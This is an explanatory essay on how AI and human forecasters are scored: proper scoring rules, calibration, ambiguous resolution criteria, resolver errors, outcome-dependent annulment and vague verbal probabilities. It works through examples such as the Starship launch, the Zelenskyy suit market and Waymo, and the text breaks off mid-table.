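# Scoring AI systems as forecasters when questions are vague or unequally important

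## How is a forecaster scored, and what does the score take for granted?

Probabilistic forecasting means assigning a probability to an event whose outcome nobody yet knows. Weather services do this every day, and thousands of volunteers do it on public forecasting platforms for elections, court rulings and rocket launches. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it too. On clearly worded questions, they forecast about as well as skilled people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant gap between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The July 2026 analysis *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares the best systems with people known for exceptional forecasting records.

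Claims of this kind depend on a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The formula is short and well understood, but the steps around it, from wording the question to averaging the results, are less well understood.

### From a question to a resolution

In April 2023 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asked its users, "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" SpaceX was about to fly Starship, a very large rocket, in complete form for the first time. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reproduce the question's full record in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. It is one of 5,516 questions they gathered to train and test an AI forecaster. Below the headline was a short background: SpaceX had received its launch licence on 14 April, and a frozen valve had stopped an attempt on the 17th. Under the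 resolution criteria, the written test that decides the answer, the question would resolve Yes if Starship "leaves the launchpad intact and under its own power" before 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 30 April.

On Metaculus, a question's resolution criteria decide its outcome, and the headline is little more than a label. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract because they define what everyone is predicting and set the terms of the scoring.

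In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) define a forecast as an estimate of P(Z = 1 | Iₜ), the probability that a question will resolve Yes (Z = 1) given the information available at time t (Iₜ), before the resolution date. An AI forecaster works from much the same material as a person. The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable environments for testing and training such systems, supplies the question, the resolution criteria and a date to treat as today. It also includes a warning that overconfidence and automatic caution both lower the score.

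The Metaculus crowd's combined forecast began at 72.5% on 17 April and was 73.4% on 20 April, the day the rocket lifted off. The rocket blew up about four minutes later, but the question resolved Yes because its criteria concerned only the liftoff.

The resolver is the person, panel or AI system that applies the resolution criteria and declares the outcome. On Metaculus, administrators do this, though for a few especially important questions the platform appoints a named individual or group to make the final decision. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) hired an expert to resolve 100 questions by hand. Even with AI assistance, this took an average of 13 minutes per question. Their automated resolver uses three AI agents that search the web, and adds a fourth, running on a different model, when the three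 disagree, which happened on 131 of 1,499 questions. Measured against the expert, the system got 4 of the 100 questions wrong, from which Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 5%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

Some questions cannot be resolved fairly, and Metaculus leaves them out of everyone's score. If nobody can establish what happened, the question resolves as "Ambiguous". If the facts are clear but the question does not fit them, the administrators annul it. One question asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature before 2026 that explained its news feed recommendations. Its author did not know that Facebook had already done so before the question opened, and the platform declared neither Yes nor No. Scoring such questions would be unfair because, if two careful people read the criteria in different but reasonable ways, one of them is likely to get a poor score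 through no fault of their own.

Annulment is fairly common. Bosse and colleagues put the historical rate on Metaculus at roughly 8% and estimate that about 4% of their own AI-written questions should be annulled. Their resolver annulled only one of the three questions that the expert would have annulled.

### The Brier score and the log score

Once a question has resolved, the outcome becomes a number, o, equal to 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Let f be the stated probability of Yes. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between them:

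Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a maximally wrong one scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question, which Halawi and colleagues treat as the score of an unskilled forecaster.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened: ln f after a Yes and ln(1 − f) after a No. Higher is better, and the best possible value is 0. For forecasts of 70% and 95% the two rules give:

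| Forecast | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Log score if Yes | Log score if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | −0.05 | −3.00 |

Raising a forecast from 70% to 95% improves the Brier score by 0.0875 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.4125 if it does not. The change therefore improves the expected score only if the forecaster thinks the event is more than 82.5% likely. The two rules diverge near 0% and 100% because the Brier score can never exceed 1, while the log score has no lower limit. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 99.9% gets a log score of −6.9 and a forecast of 100% gets minus infinity, so a single such mistake can ruin an average over hundreds of questions.

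### Why honest reporting pays

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of Yes is p and is deciding what number f to report. By the forecaster's own reckoning, the expected Brier score is

p(f − 1)² + (1 − p)f² = f² − 2pf + p = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report f appears only in the term (f − p)², which is zero when f = p and positive otherwise. A forecaster therefore gets the lowest, and best, expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 50%, and 0.2725 from saying 95%.

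A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. The log score is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports f, its expected score is p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f). The slope with respect to f is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is positive below f = p, zero at that point and negative above it, so the expected score is highest when f = p.

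Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast fell on the right side of 50%, lacks this property. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects the same 70% chance of being right whether they report 51%, 70% or 100%. A developer who selects AI systems by accuracy therefore gives them no reason to distinguish a likely event from a near-certain one. Accuracy is even less informative for rare events, since a forecaster who says 0% to every question about giant earthquakes will almost always be right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends using accuracy as a sanity check at most, and never as the main measure for yes-or-no questions.

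### Calibration and skill

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 10% of the events it puts at 10% happen. To measure calibration, evaluators sort forecasts into bins of similar probability and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of questions in that bin that resolved Yes.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and 100 questions, one on whether each cardinal will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. This is the base rate, the frequency of events of a given kind, which anybody can use as a forecast without skill. All 100 forecasts fall in a single bin, and one cardinal in the 100 becomes pope, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts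 are no help in predicting which cardinal it will be.

A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, among them the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95 candidates. This forecast is clearly more useful, but its calibration is worse. One of the five front-runners was elected, so the frequency is 20% in the 10% bin and 0% in the 0.5% bin. The frequency in the 10% bin could not have been 10%, because with five front-runners and one pope it can only be 0% or 20%.

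The Brier score ranks the two forecasts correctly, and a standard decomposition, which Bosse and colleagues apply to language models, shows why:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecast in each bin and the frequency of Yes in that bin. Refinement is the average squared gap between the frequency in each bin and the overall frequency, so it is large when a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that do not. Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency and is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. For the conclave the numbers are:

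| Forecast | Calibration error | Refinement | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every cardinal | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 10% for five front-runners, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The front-runner forecast loses 0.0005 through worse calibration and gains 0.0019 through refinement. A milder version of this tradeoff appears among real models. On Bosse and colleagues' 1,499 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5, with a calibration error of 0.015 against 0.018. But GPT-5 had higher refinement (0.076 against 0.067) and a better Brier score (0.149 against 0.155).

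### Why one outcome says little

A 70% forecast may have been good even if the event doesn't happen, because events with a true probability of 70% fail to happen three times in ten. The outcome is what Bosse and colleagues call "a single draw" from the distribution the forecaster was trying to state, so judging a forecaster takes an unusually large amount of data.

Suppose two forecasters answer a series of independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%. One always says 70% and the other always says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 when the answer is Yes and worse by 0.13 when it is No, which happens 30% of the time. Its expected lead is only 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes about 340 questions for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for telling a difference from luck.

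Real questions are also seldom independent. In September 2024, the coming US presidential election affected many questions about 2025. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with coins. A hidden fair coin determines whether a whole series of visible coins will land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. The honest forecast for each visible coin is 50%, which earns a log score of −0.69 per flip either way. A gambler who always says two-thirds averages −0.64 per flip if the hidden coin favours heads and −0.87 if it favours tails. The gambler's expected score, about −0.75, is worse than the honest forecaster's, as it must be under a proper scoring rule. But if a second gambler always says one-third, then over a long series one of the two gamblers will almost certainly finish first and the honest forecaster second. Honest forecasting therefore gives the best expected score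 under a proper scoring rule, but it may not give the best chance of topping a leaderboard.

### Two assumptions behind an average score

Even with many independent questions, an average score measures useful forecasting only if each question has one agreed answer and an average over questions reflects what matters.

The proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score treats the outcome as a fact about the world. In practice, the outcome is whatever the resolver declares, and people can disagree about what that should be. Suppose two friends rely on a 70% forecast of good weather for a picnic, and the day turns out dry, cold and windy. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the friend who only wanted to stay dry judges the outcome, and 0.49 if the friend who hoped to sit in the sun does.

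Written criteria narrow this gap but do not always close it. The Starship criteria required that the rocket leave the launchpad "intact". The author surely meant an intact rocket, but the phrase could also mean an intact launchpad, and the liftoff damaged the pad. The crowd's forecast of 73.4% has a Brier score of 0.07 on the sensible reading and 0.54 on the perverse one. A participant in the LessWrong web forum discussion *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* remarks that it is not uncommon on Metaculus for a question's official resolution to differ from its fairly clear answer because of something most people would consider a technicality.

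The average usually gives every question the same weight, regardless of its importance. Suppose a town scores two weather forecasters over a year. The first averages a Brier score of 0.05 on 364 ordinary days of rain or no rain, and gives a 5% chance to a flood that happens on the remaining day. The second averages 0.06 on the ordinary days and gives the flood a 95% chance. Over the whole year, the first averages 0.052 and the second 0.060. Lower Brier scores are better, so the forecaster who missed the flood ranks higher.

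The Brier score also leaves little room for improvement on rare events. A forecaster who knows only the base rate b can expect a score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a coin toss but only 0.0475 for an event with a base rate of 5%. Paleka and colleagues consider 100 questions, half about coin tosses and half about such 5% events. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses averages 0.125. A forecaster who has no skill on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses averages about 0.10, and ranks higher.

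## What does a score measure when a question can be read in more than one way?

The outcome in a scoring formula is whatever the resolver declares, so a forecaster's best report is the probability that the resolver declares Yes. This can differ from the probability that the event happens, but only if people read the question differently or the resolver makes a mistake.

### Forecasting the resolver

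The guide *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, from the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, includes the question "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo runs driverless taxis, so "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these may happen months apart.

Suppose the question has a deadline of next June. A forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that Waymo will carry a paying passenger in London by then, and a 70% chance that it will at least have announced a service. The forecaster also thinks the resolver is 40% likely to accept an announcement and 60% likely to insist on a passenger. The probability of a Yes is then

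0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34%.

Reporting 34% gives an expected Brier score of 0.224. Reporting 10%, the right answer on the narrow reading, gives 0.282, and reporting 70%, the right answer on the broad reading, gives 0.354. So 34% is the best report, although it is not the probability of a yes on either reading. A transport planner who takes it as the chance that Waymo's driverless taxis will carry passengers will overestimate that chance more than threefold, and an investor who takes it as the chance of the announcement will underestimate that chance by about half.

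The score on an ambiguous question depends on knowledge of both the event and how the resolver will read the question, and the second can be more valuable. Suppose one forecaster knows exactly what Waymo will do but not which reading the resolver will choose. If Waymo would not carry passengers without announcing a service, there is a 60% chance that it announces one and carries nobody. The outcome then depends on the reading, so the forecaster says 40%, the chance that the resolver counts an announcement alone, and expects a Brier score of 0.24. In every other case the forecaster scores a perfect 0, so the overall expected score is 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144. A second forecaster has no special knowledge of Waymo but knows which reading the resolver will choose. This forecaster says 70% if an announcement is enough and 10% if Waymo must carry passengers, for an expected score of 0.138, slightly better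 than the first forecaster's.

In 2025, traders on Polymarket, a site where people bet cryptocurrency on events, bet on a question that could be read in more than one way. The market, which opened in May, was on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, a photograph or video of him in a suit by 30 June would be enough for a Yes. On 24 June he went to a NATO event in a jacket and trousers that seemed to be cut from the same fabric, but in a less traditional shape than a classic Western suit. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reported that more than $160 million depended on the definition of "suit".

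Polymarket leaves disputed resolutions to UMA, a system whose users put up cryptocurrency to vote on the outcome. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes these users as anonymous traders who work out the answer in an online chatroom. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that a market on whether Zelenskyy would wear a suit first resolved Yes on 1 July, then No after UMA intervened. One user complained that countless articles in reputable media had pointed to a Yes, and alleged that large UMA holders had manipulated the result.

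A forecaster who had studied only the photographs might reasonably have said 80%. One who had studied UMA's voters would have known that UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, as The Defiant also reported. Most of the money was bet in line with that precedent. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, a community handbook, records that "Yes" shares never traded above 20 cents in the final window. A "Yes" share pays one dollar if the question resolves Yes, so the price implied a chance of 20% or less. On this question, a 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 and an 80% forecast gets 0.64. The difference reflects knowledge of UMA's voters and has very little to do with what Zelenskyy wore.

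In June 2026, a Polymarket market stalled in a similar dispute over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

Some forecasters may look for such gaps to exploit them, but anyone who wants a good score has an incentive to predict what the resolver will decide, even if they have no wish to game the scoring.

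### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The Waymo question has two valid readings, whereas label noise occurs when a question has a clear answer and the resolver records the wrong one. For example, Bosse and colleagues generated a question about whether OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, would add at least five Venezuela-related people or entities to its sanctions list in the last months of 2025. A careful search of the list can settle this. But they found that their AI agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro got it wrong, because the agents took a lack of search results to mean that nothing had happened.

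Let p be the true probability of the event, and let e be the chance that the resolver records the opposite of the truth. A recorded Yes can come about in two ways. Either the event happens and the resolver gets it right, or the event does not happen and the resolver gets it wrong:

P(recorded Yes) = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p).

This is the best report under any strictly proper scoring rule. It moves forecasts towards 50%, and moves extreme forecasts the most. If the resolver errs 5% of the time, a forecaster who believes 50% should say 50%, one who believes 98% should say 93.2%, and one who believes 2% should say 6.8%.

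If 1,000 questions each have a true probability of 2%, about 20 of the events will happen, and the resolver will correctly record 19 of them as Yes. It will also wrongly record Yes for 49 of the 980 events that don't happen. Nearly three-quarters of the 68 recorded Yeses will therefore be errors.

The expected scores for a true probability of 2% are:

| Report | Log score, no errors | Log score, 5% errors | Brier score, no errors | Brier score, 5% errors |
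|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.098 | −0.285 | 0.0196 | 0.0657 |
| 6.8% | −0.123 | −0.248 | 0.0219 | 0.0634 |

When every outcome is recorded correctly, the honest forecaster does better on both scores. When 5% are recorded wrongly, the honest forecaster does worse by 0.036 per question on the log score and 0.0023 on the Brier score. The gap is larger on the log score because it heavily penalizes a very low forecast when the outcome is wrongly recorded as Yes. Someone who honestly reports 0.1% scores about 0.15 worse per question than someone who gives the best report, 5.1%.

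Errors of this size can also change which forecaster scores better. Suppose events have a true probability of 5%, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 12%. If every question is resolved correctly, the first forecaster leads by an average of 0.0049 on the Brier score. If the resolver errs 5% of the time, it records a Yes on 9.5% of the questions. That is closer to 12% than to 5%, so the second forecaster leads by 0.0014. Asking more questions would make this wrong ranking more certain.

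One might reply that few questions have true probabilities so close to 0% or 100%. Paleka and colleagues examine this objection in an appendix. They imagine a stream of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so that extreme ones are rare, and a resolver that flips each outcome with the same chance, η. One forecaster reports the true probabilities. Another clamps them, which means raising everything below some level t to t and lowering everything above 1 − t to 1 − t. With the sign of the log score reversed, so that lower is better, the honest forecaster expects ½ + η and the clamping forecaster expects

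½ + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t).

This is lowest at t = 2η/(1 + 2η). At that level, clamping improves the score by 2η − ln(1 + 2η), which is positive for every error rate between 0% and 50%. With 5% errors, the best clamp is 9.1%. It is above 5% because it replaces every forecast from 0% to 9.1% with a single number, and the resolver records a Yes on 9.1% of the questions whose true probabilities are in that range.

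The gain from clamping in this model is small, at 0.0047 per question against an average score of about 0.55. Clamping is a crude adjustment, and a forecaster who instead applied p + e(1 − 2p) to every question would gain 0.0069. At an error rate of 1%, the gain from clamping falls to 0.0002. Label noise therefore gives forecasters a real but weak reason to misreport when the set of questions is evenly spread and the resolver is careful. The reason is much stronger when unlikely events dominate the set.

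Some developers already clamp their bots' forecasts, which means capping the highest and lowest probabilities. The maker of TomL2bot did this in a Metaculus tournament for 96 AI forecasters in the second quarter of 2025. TomL2bot finished eighth, while Metaculus's own bot running on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 18th. The cap was meant to protect against the model's occasional overconfidence, not resolver errors. TomL2bot's maker had also reviewed its output by hand, so it is unclear how much the cap contributed. Even if a cap did help, the final ranking alone would not show whether it had reduced losses from overconfidence or from resolver errors.

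Equal error rates in both directions are also a simplification. A resolver that relies on web searches will miss obscure events more often than it invents them, as on the sanctions question. Let e₁ be the chance of recording No when the truth is Yes, and e₀ the chance of recording Yes when the truth is No. Then

P(recorded Yes) = p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀.

If a resolver misses 10% of real events but never records one that didn't happen, the forecast with the best expected score is 1.8% for an event with a 2% chance and 81% for an event with a 90% chance. Raising low forecasts to a minimum value would make the score worse in this case. A forecaster therefore needs to know more than the overall error rate to decide whether to adjust a forecast up or down.

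### Correcting for a known error rate

If the error rates are known, the scorer can remove the incentive to misreport. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapt a method from machine learning, where researchers use it to train systems on mislabelled data. Let S(f, 1) and S(f, 0) be the ordinary scores of a forecast f after a true Yes and a true No. The corrected scores are:

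After a recorded Yes: [(1 − e₀)S(f, 1) − e₁S(f, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

After a recorded No: [(1 − e₁)S(f, 0) − e₀S(f, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

If the event happens, the resolver records Yes with probability 1 − e₁ and No with probability e₁. Weighting the two corrected scores by these probabilities cancels the S(f, 0) terms and leaves S(f, 1). If the event does not happen, the S(f, 1) terms cancel instead and leave S(f, 0). On average, a forecaster therefore gets the score that a perfect record would have given, so honest reporting again gives the best expected score.

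For a forecast of 2% and error rates of 5% in both directions, the corrected log score is −4.13 after a recorded Yes and +0.20 after a recorded No. The ordinary scores would be −3.91 and −0.02. A log score is normally never above zero, but the positive score here offsets the penalties the forecaster can expect from false Yeses on other questions. If the true probability is 2%, the expected corrected score is −0.098 for someone who reports 2% and −0.123 for someone who reports 6.8%. These match the scores in the table's column without errors.

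The correction makes scores noisier. It widens the gap between the score after a Yes and the score after a No by a factor of 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁), where e₀ and e₁ are the two error rates, and it multiplies the variance by the square of that factor. The variance rises by 23% with 5% errors in each direction and nearly triples with 20% errors. If the two rates add up to 100%, the record contains no information about the truth, and the formula divides by zero.

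A more serious limit is that the scorer has to know the error rates. Suppose the scorer assumes 5% errors in both directions when the real rate is 1%. For an event with a true probability of 2%, the resolver records Yes about 3% of the time, less than the 5% that the assumed errors alone would produce. The best report under the corrected Brier score is then 0%. Under the corrected log score, a forecaster can raise its expected score without limit by moving closer to 0%. Too large a correction therefore rewards extreme forecasts, which uncorrected label noise discourages.

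Estimates of resolver error rates are imprecise enough for this to matter. For Bosse and colleagues' resolver, the interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. If all those errors were symmetric flips, the forecast that scores best for a 2% event, without a correction for the errors, would be anywhere from 3.5% to 11.4%. A single rate for the whole set also hides differences between questions, since election results are easy to look up but an obscure grant award may not be.

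Liu and Chen offer a way to estimate the error rates without checking answers against the truth. They compare how often two and three people give the same answer to the same question, and work back from those agreement rates to the error rates. The scorer needs only one outside fact, which is whether the true answer is Yes for more than half of the questions. But the calculation requires people's errors to be independent once the truth is fixed. Ambiguous wording violates this because it tends to mislead many people in the same direction. AI resolvers violate it too. Bosse and colleagues used three Gemini agents, two of which had identical prompts. Those two disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third on 100 or more. Agents that tend to make the same mistakes will agree on wrong answers, so an estimate based on agreement would make them look more reliable than they are.

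*Replication Markets* (2020) describes using the method in a project that gathered confidence ratings for scientific claims. The project used participants' own predictions to estimate a stand-in for the truth and that stand-in's error rates. *Replication Markets* acknowledges that, without verified outcomes, little can be claimed about whether the project found the real best experts. No version of the correction can choose between two reasonable readings of a question, because errors can't be defined until somebody has decided what the right answer is.

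### When annulment depends on the outcome

Leaving a bad question out of everyone's score is often safe. If the resolver annuls 20% of the questions that would have resolved Yes and 20% of those that would have resolved No, the proportion of Yeses doesn't change, and forecasters still do best by reporting honestly.

Annulment causes a problem when one outcome makes it more likely. Suppose a question asks whether new claims for US unemployment benefits will exceed a high threshold, and the criteria accept only the government's published figure. A long government shutdown could both raise claims and stop the government from publishing the figure. Let the true probability of Yes be 30%, and suppose the resolver annuls the question in 50% of Yes cases and 5% of No cases.

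Out of 1,000 such questions, 300 would be Yeses and 700 would be Nos. The resolver annuls 150 of the Yeses and 35 of the Nos, which leaves 815 questions that count. Of these, 150 are Yeses, or 18.4%. In general, with a₁ as the annulment rate for Yes cases and a₀ as the rate for No cases, the best report is

p(1 − a₁) / [p(1 − a₁) + (1 − p)(1 − a₀)].

On the questions that count, a forecaster who says 18.4% expects a Brier score of 0.150, and one who says 30% expects 0.164. The first forecaster gets the better (lower) score by estimating the probability of a Yes given that the question counts. A government office that used this forecast to plan for a surge in claims would be badly misled, because the forecast leaves out many of the cases in which the surge comes with a shutdown.

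Avoiding annulment does not help. If the resolver declares No in all 185 cases where annulment would have been right, 150 of the 1,000 questions resolve Yes and the best-scoring forecast drops to 15%. For the same events, the best-scoring forecast is 30%, 18% or 15%, depending on how the resolver treats missing data.

Current AI systems differ in how readily they annul questions. Bosse and colleagues note that none of their three Gemini agents would have annulled any question. All five annulments in the set came from Claude Opus 4.5, the model that broke ties. One question asked whether the US transport department would list certain road safety grants on its website between October and December 2025. Gemini checked the current page, found a "last updated" date inside that window and resolved the question. Depending on its prompt, Opus either recognised that it could not verify the answer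 or found copies of the page saved during the right period in the Wayback Machine, an internet archive.

### How often this happens

The best recent evidence comes from the same study, because Bosse and colleagues generated their questions automatically and had people check them. They began with 2,500 seeds, short texts meant to suggest a topic, with 2,000 taken from news articles and 500 from forecasts of large US companies' future revenue. For each seed, an AI agent with web access proposed one to seven rough questions, and another agent added precise resolution criteria, producing 14,073 refined questions in total.

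Other agents then rated each question. To be kept, a question needed the top rating of "great" for both quality and lack of ambiguity, and a "very certainly yes" on whether an AI agent could resolve it. These filters and the removal of duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine.

Outside experts read 149 of the surviving questions and still rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. They found another 25 clear enough but trivial or uninteresting. An estimated 4% of the full set should have been annulled, with an interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. That is nearly 60 of the 1,499 questions, but the automated resolver annulled only five, so it probably resolved several dozen as Yes or No when it should have annulled them.

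The four errors in the 100 checked resolutions were one false Yes, one false No and two missed annulments. These are too few to tell whether this resolver errs more often in one direction, which a scorer would need to know to apply Liu and Chen's correction.

Other sources report similar figures. In its tournament in the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus gave professional forecasters 100 of the questions and annulled four of those 100. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for an earlier system that resolved machine-written questions through an AI search engine. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, the company's summary of the work Bosse and colleagues did there, compares the 4% with Metaculus's 8%. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the interval around the 4% reaches just past 8% and because all the automated questions were due to resolve within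 about three months, which leaves little time for a source to disappear or a definition to change.

None of these figures measures ambiguity directly. The expert would have annulled three questions, one because the US government shutdown had halted data collection and two because the named sources did not publish the required data, but none because it had two readings. When a question has two readings, a resolver may choose one without noticing the other, and the question then counts as a success. A check by a single expert cannot reveal this, because it only measures agreement with that expert's reading. A better test would be to have two people resolve the same questions separately and count how often they disagree.

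Even a few per cent of wrongly recorded outcomes can matter, because the differences between good forecasters are also small. In the same study, the Brier scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini differed by only 0.006, about the same as the gap that 5% label noise reversed in the example of the 5% and 12% forecasts. The ranking of the two models may well be right, but statistical significance alone cannot establish that. Bosse and colleagues resampled their questions 10,000 times, and GPT-5 came out ahead in 99.1% of the samples, but this test accounts for luck in the choice of questions and assumes that every recorded outcome is correct.

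### Do tighter criteria solve the problem?

One obvious remedy is to write better questions. FutureSearch's guide claims that "Most bad forecasts are bad questions" and recommends deciding what event counts, naming the document that would prove it and putting the deadline in the question itself. Anyone who takes a question from a betting market should copy the criteria word for word, because a summary tends to leave out the edge cases that decide close calls. The guide also suggests an easy test. If an AI forecaster's written reasoning is about what the question means instead of what will happen, the criteria are too loose.

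This advice would have prevented much of the trouble described above. A rule that any matching jacket and trousers count as a suit would probably have settled the Zelenskyy market within hours. So would a rule requiring a classic Western cut, but with the opposite result. The two rules would make the market about different questions, though. Somebody who wanted to know whether Zelenskyy would set aside his usual military-style clothes for a summit would learn a lot from a market that used the first rule and very little from one that used the second.

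Tight criteria can fail to match the asker's purpose without anyone noticing, because the mismatch causes no disputes or annulments. Suppose an asker cares about an event with a probability of 30%. A loosely worded question leaves the decision to a resolver whose judgement the asker would reject 10% of the time, whether or not the event happens. The best forecast is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. A tightly worded replacement never causes an argument, but its criteria miss the event half the time when it happens and count it 10% of the time when it doesn't. The best forecast is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22%. An audit would find no label noise in the tight question, but its best forecast is twice as far from the 30% the asker wanted.

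Precise criteria can also be met in ways that nobody had in mind. A question about whether an incident in the South China Sea will kill anyone sounds like it is about military conflict, but it would resolve Yes if a warship accidentally hit a fishing boat and killed someone on board. Adding an exception for accidents helps with that case, but people can then disagree about what counts as an accident. Letting a panel of experts decide keeps the question close to its purpose, but forecasters are then predicting what the panel will decide.

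Automatically written questions can be very specific. Paleka and colleagues examined a set that other researchers had generated from news reports. One question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024. The question is clear, but nobody would have thought to ask it beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the set were this specific, though they admit that this judgement is subjective. Bosse and colleagues largely avoided this problem by writing their questions before the events. However, they treated unambiguous resolution as a primary aim and relevance to decisions as a secondary one. A filter that keeps one question in nine, partly for clarity, may well discard important questions that are hard to state precisely.

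When the question writer knows the possible readings in advance, asking about each one separately is better than choosing one. A forecaster would then give 10% for a paying Waymo passenger in London and 70% for an announcement, and the planner and the investor could each use the number they need. Nobody would have to guess the resolver's reading, and each forecast would get its own score. Each extra reading needs its own resolution, which takes about 13 minutes if an expert does it by hand. The method fails when the writer does not foresee the second reading, as probably happened with the word "intact" in the Starship question.

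## How can hedged or unspecific forecasts be scored?

Forecasts can be vague, just as questions can. A scoring rule needs a probability and a clearly defined outcome, but an analyst might write only that "tensions on the border will likely rise next month". "Likely" could mean 55% or 90%, and almost any month of bad news would make "tensions will rise" true.

Vague probabilities and vague content need different fixes. Replacing "likely" with "90% likely" makes the probability precise but leaves the content vague. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance that tensions will rise may consistently earn excellent Brier scores without helping anyone make a decision.

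### How much readers disagree about "likely"

In 1951, Sherman Kent, a historian at the CIA, helped write an intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him, and the chances they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%. He told the story in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, where he proposed tying each phrase to a number, such as about 93% for "almost certain" and about 75% for "probable".

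Misunderstandings of this kind can be harmful. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes one that preceded the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but in their written report to President Kennedy they wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected people to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

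Researchers have since asked many people to put numbers on such words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) summarise this work in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz pooled 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that populations broadly agreed about most of them, even though individuals varied a good deal. The main exception was "possible". Some people put it near zero, apparently taking it to mean "not ruled out", and others put it near 50%. Later studies found that people are less precise about negative words such as "unlikely" than about positive ones.

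The same reader may give one phrase different values in different sentences. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, cites experiments in which people read a phrase as a higher probability when the event was common or, among equally common events, when the consequences were severe. A dictionary that gives each phrase its average value will therefore be wrong for some sentences as well as for some readers.

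### What rounding costs

An agency could reduce misunderstandings by teaching everyone the same scale. US intelligence guidelines define seven bands of probability, each with its own phrases, but analysts don't always use them. Friedman and colleagues point to a 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election. It explained a seven-band scale, but its key judgements used none of those terms and were given with "high" and "moderate" confidence instead.

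Even a scale that everyone follows discards information, because an analyst who believes 60% and one who believes 70% have to use the same word. If a forecaster's belief p is correct, reporting a rounded number r worsens the expected Brier score by (r − p)². Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the forecaster rounds each one to the middle of one of k equal bins. The average loss is then 1/(12k²):

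| Way of expressing probability | Number of bins | Average loss in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs such as "we assess" | 2 | 0.0208 |
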